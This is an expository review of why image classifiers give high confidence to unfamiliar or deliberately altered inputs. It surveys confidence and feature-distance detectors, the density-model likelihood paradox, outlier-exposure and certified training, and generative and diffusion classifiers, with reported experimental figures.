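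The effect was weak for handwritten digits, where a second network still recognised about 94% of the most heavily altered images. It was strong for larger photographs. Borji altered images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a ResNet-152 still gave them the same labels with near certainty. CLIP, choosing among the ten classes, correctly labelled about 33% of the most altered images, compared with 61% of photographs with noise of the same size. Nobody tested people on these images, and the test covered only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

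### What each detector flagged

With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on held-out photographs, the softmax and energy detectors flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. This almost follows from how Borji made the images. The search drives confidence towards 100%, which is higher than the network's confidence on many photographs, and a high logit for one class also keeps the energy score high. Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns should get past a confidence detector for the same reason. A calibration check also fails on Borji's images because Borji counted the original label as correct, so the network's near-total confidence matched its perfect accuracy.

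The Mahalanobis detector flagged every altered image made with the ResNet-18 and nearly all of those made with the ResNet-152, but only 43% to 50% of those made with a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. But a detector that compared the direction of an image's features, and not their length, with its nearest neighbours in the training set flagged none of the ResNet-18's images. The features of those images may therefore have been unusually long, or they may have departed slightly from normal in directions that hardly vary among photographs. Either would raise the Mahalanobis score without changing the overall direction much.

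Even the perfect result does not show that the detector could tell whether an object was present. It flagged all the altered images at a distance of only 1, where people still recognised 88% of them. It also flagged 98% of ordinary adversarial examples, which people recognise easily. The detector apparently responds to signs of alteration in the features, whether or not the object is still recognisable. It lost its advantage when Borji took the detector into account in making the images.

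Adversarial training did not help. One adversarially trained network kept the right label for 45% of images under an ordinary attack, but the search for heavily altered images succeeded against it every time. Across the CIFAR-10 networks and defences, resistance to small changes was almost uncorrelated with resistance to large ones (about −0.02). This is unsurprising because adversarial training addresses only small changes.

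Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers have a more general problem, which is that they don't measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Confidence measures how sure the network is about which listed class to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on photographs of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and the features it computed for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score ranked a photograph from the trained classes as more familiar than one of a dog only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A different measure of distance can't help much if the features are nearly the same.

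On ImageNet, Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the best combinations for one collection of images made detection worse on others. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the right combinations in advance.

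### Do density models reject unfamiliar images?

A density model learns from unlabelled images to estimate the density p(x). Nguyen and colleagues had wanted to use p(x) to discount the labels of unlikely inputs, and by 2018 there were models that seemed good enough for this.

A *normalising flow* is an invertible network, like those of Jacobsen and colleagues, that turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x) of the same length. Training makes the lists follow a bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate. The density of the image is then

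p(x) = (density of the bell curve at f(x)) × (how much f stretches the space around x).

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow-based model, on one set of images and measured the density it gave to another set. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

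| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The difference was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image, so the density of a typical house number was higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. A detector that rejected images with low densities would reject the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

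Two other kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also gave higher density to images of house numbers, and averaging five flows did not fix this. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow.

The density a flow assigns to a fooling input probably depends on how the input looks. Kumano and colleagues' black images with five coloured pixels are almost uniform, so a flow might rate them as very likely. Static should get a low density. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) found that adding even slight random noise to the house numbers lowered their density enough for a flow to separate them almost perfectly from CIFAR-10 photographs. The densities suggested here for fooling inputs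 are predictions, since neither study tested images made to fool a classifier.

### Why simple images score so well

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers have about the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Suppose every value in the training images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this perfectly. For images with the same mean and variance v, the average logarithm of the density per value is

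−½ ln(2π) − v/2.

The training images have v = 1. A duller set with v = 0.25 scores 0.375 higher per value, or 1,152 higher over 3,072 values, even though the model has made no error. Using an approximation, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that a simplified version of Glow should assign higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, whatever its weights. They also raised the density of both sets by making the images greyer.

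In this example, the most likely single image is the one with every value at 0, but the model would virtually never generate it. The sum of a random image's squared values is about 3,072 and almost always between 2,800 and 3,300, whereas the blank image's sum is 0. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between density models. The method also can't flag unfamiliar images whose densities fall in the normal range.

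*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can give a high density to a region so small that it has almost no probability, and that simple images occupy such regions. This would explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers, even though they assign them such high densities.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) explain in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that each step in a flow like Glow alters some of the pixels using the others, and that the density is high when the flow can predict the altered pixels accurately. A flow can predict a pixel well by copying its neighbours, which works for digits as well as for clothes. A flow trained only on clothing also predicted the altered pixels of digits accurately. Flows can separate the two when explicitly trained to do so. They also detected unfamiliar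 images better when trained on another network's high-level features instead of pixels.

Kim and Yoon put several of these ideas into one equation from earlier work. If P is the training distribution and Q the unfamiliar one, the average log-density of images from P minus that of images from Q is

(mismatch between Q and the model) − (mismatch between P and the model) + (entropy of Q − entropy of P).

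Entropy measures how varied the images are. If house numbers are much less varied than photographs, the last term is strongly negative and can outweigh the first, even when the model fits the training images perfectly.

One remedy adds random noise to every input before measuring its density. The amount depends on how closely the input's features, taken from a separate network, resemble stored features of the training images. Less familiar inputs receive more noise, which lowers their density. The method ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones in all ten pairs of datasets tested. It worked about as well when the density model, a normalizing flow, received only the noise and none of the image. In that version, the density measured only the amount of noise, which was already set by the feature comparison. The method is therefore closer to a feature-distance detector than to a successful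 use of density.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections, such as comparing the densities from two models or allowing for how simple an image is. It notes that they all still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers.

### Density depends on how one measures the input

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not solve the problem. Density is probability per unit of space, so stretching or squeezing the scale used to measure an input changes its density.

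Suppose an object's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. We could record the same brightness as z = x² or z = x³ and recover x from either. The density of z is the density of x divided by the slope of z as a function of x, which is 2x for the square and 3x² for the cube.

| Scale | Density | Dim object (x = 0.1) | Bright object (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
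| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 2 / (3x) | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The dim object looks like the anomaly on the first scale, neither object does on the second, and the bright one does on the third, although the objects and their probabilities stay the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can give the points of a distribution any densities. Testing whether an input's density is typical doesn't avoid the problem, because every input is typical on a scale where the density is the same everywhere.

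Their argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how one records it. appliedAI TransferLab reports that the conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because its reviewers did not accept this principle. A journal published the paper in 2021. One can reasonably reply that some scales suit a purpose better than others, and Kirichenko and colleagues' better results with high-level features fit that view. But choosing the scale means deciding beforehand which differences between images matter, and a density model can't determine that from the data alone.

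### What recent benchmarks contain

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The eight sets of unfamiliar images included photographs of unlisted species, textures, handwritten digits, and synthetic images that test for particular weaknesses, such as failing to handle a broken camera sensor. The synthetic images are the closest of the eight sets to fooling inputs, but Krumpl and colleagues don't describe them as optimised to raise a network's confidence.

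No detector was best for every network. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in results, and the combination of network and detector for another 21%. Several detectors had their best or nearly their best results on the standard ResNet-50, the network researchers usually test them on. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly.

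The study also supports Li and colleagues' complaint that confidence mixes up two kinds of doubt. The network gave a photograph higher confidence than an unfamiliar image about 91% of the time when it classified the photograph correctly, but only 68% of the time when it misclassified it. For a detector based on the nearest training features, the corresponding figures were 89% and 84%.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026) took their unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. They examined 2,597 test photographs that an earlier project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 in which annotators agreed on a specific object outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar photographs. Depending on the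 classifier, the best detector still accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the unfamiliar ones.

Other collections are much easier for detectors. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, the best detector accepted 65.0% of the new images, 16.9% of a recent collection called NINCO and 1.2% of a set of plants. An older collection, ImageNet-O, resembles fooling inputs because researchers chose images of unlisted things that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a listed class. The best detector accepted 18.0% of those. However, they show real objects, and the researchers selected them rather than optimising them.

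Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested image-text models, which can compare an image with any list of names. Their detector measured what share of an image's total similarity went to ImageNet's class names rather than to a list of other names. When a language model wrote the other list, naming close relatives of each class, the best image-text model accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images. With the correct names of the 522 unlisted objects, it accepted 6%. The features therefore contained enough information to separate most of the images, but the detector lacked the right alternative names. It is less clear what list would help with static or a jumble of parts, since neither has an object name that could be offered as an alternative to "lion".

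Borji's tests suggest that these benchmarks poorly predict how well a detector flags optimised images. On the ResNet-18, the softmax detector flagged 53% of images of house numbers, a typical benchmark set, but none of the heavily altered photographs. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 70% of the house numbers and all of the altered photographs.

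## Can training make a network withhold confidence?

Training can make a network unsure about inputs it would otherwise label confidently. Training on noise lowers its confidence in noise, and training on unrelated photographs lowers its confidence in many other photographs. It is harder to lower its confidence in inputs found by deliberately searching for confident answers. Mathematical guarantees so far cover only small changes to an image that someone has checked, or inputs extremely far from the data. Classifiers built from generative models choose labels differently, but their probabilities must still sum to one across the listed classes.

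### Penalising confidence on noise

Besides proving that confidence can approach 100% far from the data, Hein and colleagues tried to lower it through training. They minimised a loss with two parts:

(average of −ln p(correct class | x) over training images x) + λ × (average of ln(confidence on z) over noise images z).

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy. With ten classes, the logarithm in the second part is 0 when the network is certain and −2.3 when it gives every class 10%, so minimising the loss pushes the network towards an even split on noise. The researchers set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random values, then blurred them all and restored the contrast.

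A stricter version applies the penalty where the network is most confident near each noise image. To look for that point, a 40-step gradient search alters the noise to raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Plain noise | Worst-case noise |
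|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise stopped the network from labelling plain noise confidently, but a search could still find a nearby image that it labelled with near certainty. Worst-case training largely prevented this, even when the test search ran for 200 steps instead of 40. It also did not reduce accuracy, since the error rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary network. For handwritten digits, training on plain noise was enough to lower mean confidence on optimised noise to 10.2%.

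Neither method lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects outside the ten classes. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones in structure.

Protection against other kinds of noise was also uneven. In the test with noise brightened within the permitted range, worst-case training cut the share of images given more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 99.9% to 50.2% for a network trained on house numbers.

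### Training on unrelated photographs

*Outlier exposure* replaces the noise with a large collection of real images that don't belong to the listed classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added this penalty for each unrelated image x′:

λ × (−1/K) × (ln p(1 | x′) + … + ln p(K | x′)).

The penalty is smallest when all K classes get equal probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, it is 2.40λ, compared with 1.10λ when the logits are equal. The researchers set λ to 0.5 for images. They took outliers for the CIFAR networks from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they used photographs from other ImageNet classes.

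They then tested the networks on kinds of unfamiliar input that were absent from training. They set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and counted how many familiar photographs it wrongly flagged.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 43.5% | 28.0% |
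| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of scenes | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 72.6% | 45.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Noise with two possible values | 51.7% | 49.0% |

The Tiny ImageNet network became very good at rejecting scenes but remained poor at rejecting random noise, partly because the detector used only the highest probability. A score that compared all the probabilities with an even split across the classes raised the chance of ranking Gaussian noise as less familiar than a photograph from 76.5% to 97.1%.

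Noise is also a poor substitute for real outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs with added noise as the outliers, the network quickly learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number, since a sample of 50,000 web images worked nearly as well as the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when its only outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Adding a "reject" class, much like the "fooling" class that Nguyen and colleagues tried, worked less well than training the network to split its confidence evenly across the existing classes.

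These tests used natural images and random noise. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, instead searched for small changes that would raise confidence in unfamiliar images. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 0.01 of its range, less than three of 255 levels. Without any change, the outlier exposure network gave a random CIFAR-10 photograph higher confidence than a random house number 97.3% of the time. When the search could alter the house numbers, the figure fell to 0.0%.

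### What the guarantees cover

A search can fail to find an image that the network labels confidently even when one exists near the unfamiliar image where the search began. Worst-case training can make the network's output completely flat around that starting image, which leaves a gradient search no slope to follow. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore calculates an upper bound on confidence that holds for every nearby image.

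Their calculation follows a range of possible values through the network. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.3, each may change by 0.01, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73. Repeating this layer by layer gives a limit on how far any logit can exceed another. If that limit is 1 and there are ten classes, confidence can be at most

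1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−1)) = 23.2%.

The researchers trained networks to keep this ceiling low on web images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had a ceiling of 22.7%, so no image within 0.01 of that photograph can get higher confidence. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks, which are less accurate.

To avoid this loss of accuracy, Meinke and colleagues left the classifier alone and added a small second network, called a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an input is of the familiar kind. They combined the two as follows:

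p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) × p(familiar | x) + (1/K) × (1 − p(familiar | x)).

Only the discriminator needs a guarantee. If its output cannot exceed 5% anywhere in a neighbourhood, the overall confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.95/10, or 14.5%, even if the classifier is certain. The next table shows how often CIFAR-10 networks gave a photograph higher confidence than a house number. No attack within 0.01 can push that rate below the guaranteed figure.

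| Training | Accuracy | House numbers unaltered | After a search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Worst-case outliers | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Low ceiling (2020) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| Added discriminator (2021) | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The third row uses Hein and colleagues' worst-case training, but with photographs instead of noise as the outliers. For a similar network, Bitterwolf and colleagues had earlier reported 88.0% after a search. Meinke and colleagues found that this kind of training gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no protection. The 4.6% is a reason not to treat the 2019 result for optimised noise as a guarantee, though it doesn't contradict that result, because the training images were different.

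The guarantees differ in which inputs they cover:

- **Training on noise, worst-case noise or outliers** guarantees nothing about any input. The evidence comes entirely from tests.
- **The low-ceiling method** covers every image within a fixed change of an image for which someone has calculated the ceiling. In training, the limit was 0.01 for CIFAR-10, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.3 for handwritten digits. The ceiling may turn out to be high, and the calculation has to be repeated for each new image.
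- **The added discriminator** gives the same kind of ceiling. It also guarantees that confidence falls towards an equal share for each class as someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, provided the discriminator's final features keep changing. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held in every case they checked.
- **Certified Certain Uncertainty**, an earlier method that adds simple density models to the classifier, covers inputs far from the data and certain regions around uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it guaranteed nothing useful under their own limits on pixel changes.

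Most fooling inputs fall outside these guarantees. For CIFAR-10, the images within 0.01 of a given image fill at most a cube with sides of 0.02, or about 10⁻⁵²¹⁹ of input space. A search that starts from noise can move much further than 0.01. The guarantees also exclude Borji's heavily altered photographs, which start from images of the listed classes, because the methods are designed to protect only unfamiliar images. Meinke and colleagues found that even within the permitted changes, no current method could usefully limit how many altered outliers would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs.

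Random noise is the most favourable case. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the ceiling to all the outliers in training, a CIFAR-10 network was guaranteed to give photographs higher confidence than uniform noise 99.0% of the time. The same network was worse than an ordinary one at rejecting unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs (70.0% against 84.3%), apparently because some of the web images used as outliers showed objects from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

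### Why adversarial training changes the images

Ordinary adversarial training does not explicitly train a network to give low confidence. But images built to raise an adversarially trained network's class score often look more like the class, probably because the training removes easier ways of raising the score.

Suppose a network has to tell lions from other animals using two measurements, a mane and a faint texture. Lions measure +1 for the mane and +0.02 for the texture, and other animals measure −1 and −0.02. An ordinary network might calculate the lead for "lion" as

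5 × mane + 250 × texture.

The two measurements then contribute equally to a real lion's lead of 10. But a search that starts from an image with neither feature can reach the same lead without adding a mane, by raising the texture measurement by only 0.04.

In adversarial training, an attacker might be allowed to shift each measurement by 0.03. In the worst case for a lion, the mane drops from 1 to 0.97 and the texture from 0.02 to −0.01. The texture now favours the wrong class, so a positive weight on it increases the loss, and training removes that weight. If the network ends up with 10 × mane, a search can reach a lead of 10 only by adding a full-strength mane.

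The search stops once confidence is high enough, though, and an image of one or more loose manes, with no lion, may reach that level. Adversarial training also uses only images close to photographs and doesn't penalise confidence in static. That would explain why one of the robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested still accepted images that looked like noise, and why Borji's search still succeeded against an adversarially trained network.

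### Choosing a label by Bayes' rule

A *generative classifier* learns what each class looks like, p(x | y), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each class:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / (sum over all listed classes k of p(x | k) × p(k)).

If all classes are equally common, the label is the class under which the input is most likely. The denominator in Bayes' rule makes the class probabilities sum to one, as softmax does, so a nonsensical input can still get high confidence.

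For the metre-long fish in the fishery example, the bell-curve factor is exp(−128) for the shorter species and exp(−98) for the longer one. Both are practically zero, but the second is exp(30) (about ten trillion) times the first, so the longer species gets almost 100%. The tiny factors show that the fish fits neither species, but the division discards that information.

Adding "another species" to the denominator would keep it. Suppose one fish in a thousand is of another species, with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 200 cm. A 35 cm fish then has about a 0.02% chance of being from another species, whereas a metre-long fish almost certainly is. Meinke and colleagues' discriminator serves a similar purpose. For images, it is difficult to decide how likely each possible image is under "something else", because that class includes static, jumbled parts and every unlisted object.

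A *joint energy model* combines a classifier and a density model in one network. It treats exp(z_y), the exponential of the logit for class y, as proportional to the joint probability of the image and the class. Adding these values over all classes gives p(x) up to a constant. Training therefore ties the overall level of the logits to how likely the image is, which ordinary training does not do. But the model's confidence in a class is still exp(z_y) divided by that sum, which is the softmax function. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 still produce 93.6% confidence, even if their low level correctly marks the image as unlikely. Rejecting such an image requires checking that level as well as the confidence.

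Such a check depends on a reliable density estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, a density model trained on CIFAR-10, on static made by randomly setting each value to one of two levels. The model ranked the static as less likely than a photograph only 44.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Outlier exposure raised this to 56.5%.

A *diffusion classifier* uses a generator that makes images by removing noise. To classify an existing image, it follows these steps:

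1. Add a known amount of random noise to the image.
2. Give the generator the noisy image and a caption for one class, such as "a bad photo of a dog", and measure how far its prediction is from the truth.
3. Repeat with other amounts of noise and average the errors.
4. Do the same for every class and choose the one with the smallest average error.

The average error serves as a proxy for −ln p(x | y). Static may produce a large error under every caption, but one of those errors will still be the smallest. If the negative errors are used as logits, the classifier will be highly confident whenever the smallest error is far enough below the others, even if that error is large.

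### What generative classifiers respond to

Diffusion classifiers do well in the test that combines one object's shape with another's texture. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three text-to-image generators. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. People averaged 96% and an ordinary ResNet-50 21%.

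The preference for shape may come partly from the noise. Noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline, so a network that learns to remove it may depend more on coarse structure. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, it chose the shape 78% of the time, although it was not a generative classifier. Its accuracy across 17 sets of distorted or unusual images fell from 56% to 43%, so a preference for shape can come with worse recognition.

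There is also evidence that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained classifiers on data in which an irrelevant property often went with the label. In one set of portraits, for example, few of the people with blond hair were men, so a network could use gender to predict hair colour. The table gives accuracy on the group where the shortcut fails most or, for the tissue slides, on images from a new hospital.

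| Task | Ordinary classifier | Best of three remedies for shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

Once a shortcut, such as the stripes that separated zebras from lions, has made an ordinary classifier confident about an example, the classifier learns little more from it. A generative classifier still has to account for the rest of the input. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on the comments and measured how strongly the examples that fit the shortcut kept changing each one. The influence of these examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but grew slightly in the generative one. The generative classifier was less accurate on ordinary test comments,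 at 79.8% compared with 90.6%.

The advantage of generative classifiers also depends on the data. In an artificial task, one cue was reliable and a shortcut was right 90% of the time. A simple generative classifier learned to ignore the shortcut from as few as 16 examples. When the reliable cue varied four times as much within each class, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one, both overall and on examples where the shortcut failed.

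Generative classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an image-text model that uses the same text encoder. When they changed the texture of the background, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4%, and OpenCLIP's fell from 97.5% to 90.1%. With no background, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 81.3% and OpenCLIP's was 97.1%.

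They trace this to the way the classifier adds up errors over the whole image, which gives large areas more influence than small ones. In another test, each classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one that named a wrong object. The diffusion classifier chose correctly 95.3% of the time when the wrong name replaced the largest object's name, but 58.5% of the time, not far above guessing, when it replaced a smaller object's name and the largest object came last in the caption. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8% in the same two cases. However, the diffusion classifier attached one object's colour to another less often than OpenCLIP did.

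A classifier can strongly prefer shape and still rely heavily on background, because the coarse structure that survives added noise includes both the object and the background. This suggests that in a fooling input, a large area of suitable background might affect the label more than the absence or wrong assembly of a small object. The experiments did not test this, and none of the three studies searched for images that would fool a generative classifier.

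Such a search is possible in principle, since a gradient can show how to change an image so that one caption's error falls relative to the others. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which Jaini and colleagues and Li and colleagues also consider too great for practical use of these classifiers. With the 50 noise levels that Fathi and colleagues used, classifying one image among 1,000 classes would take 50,000 runs of the network. An attacker could reduce the work by comparing the target class with only its closest rivals at each step.
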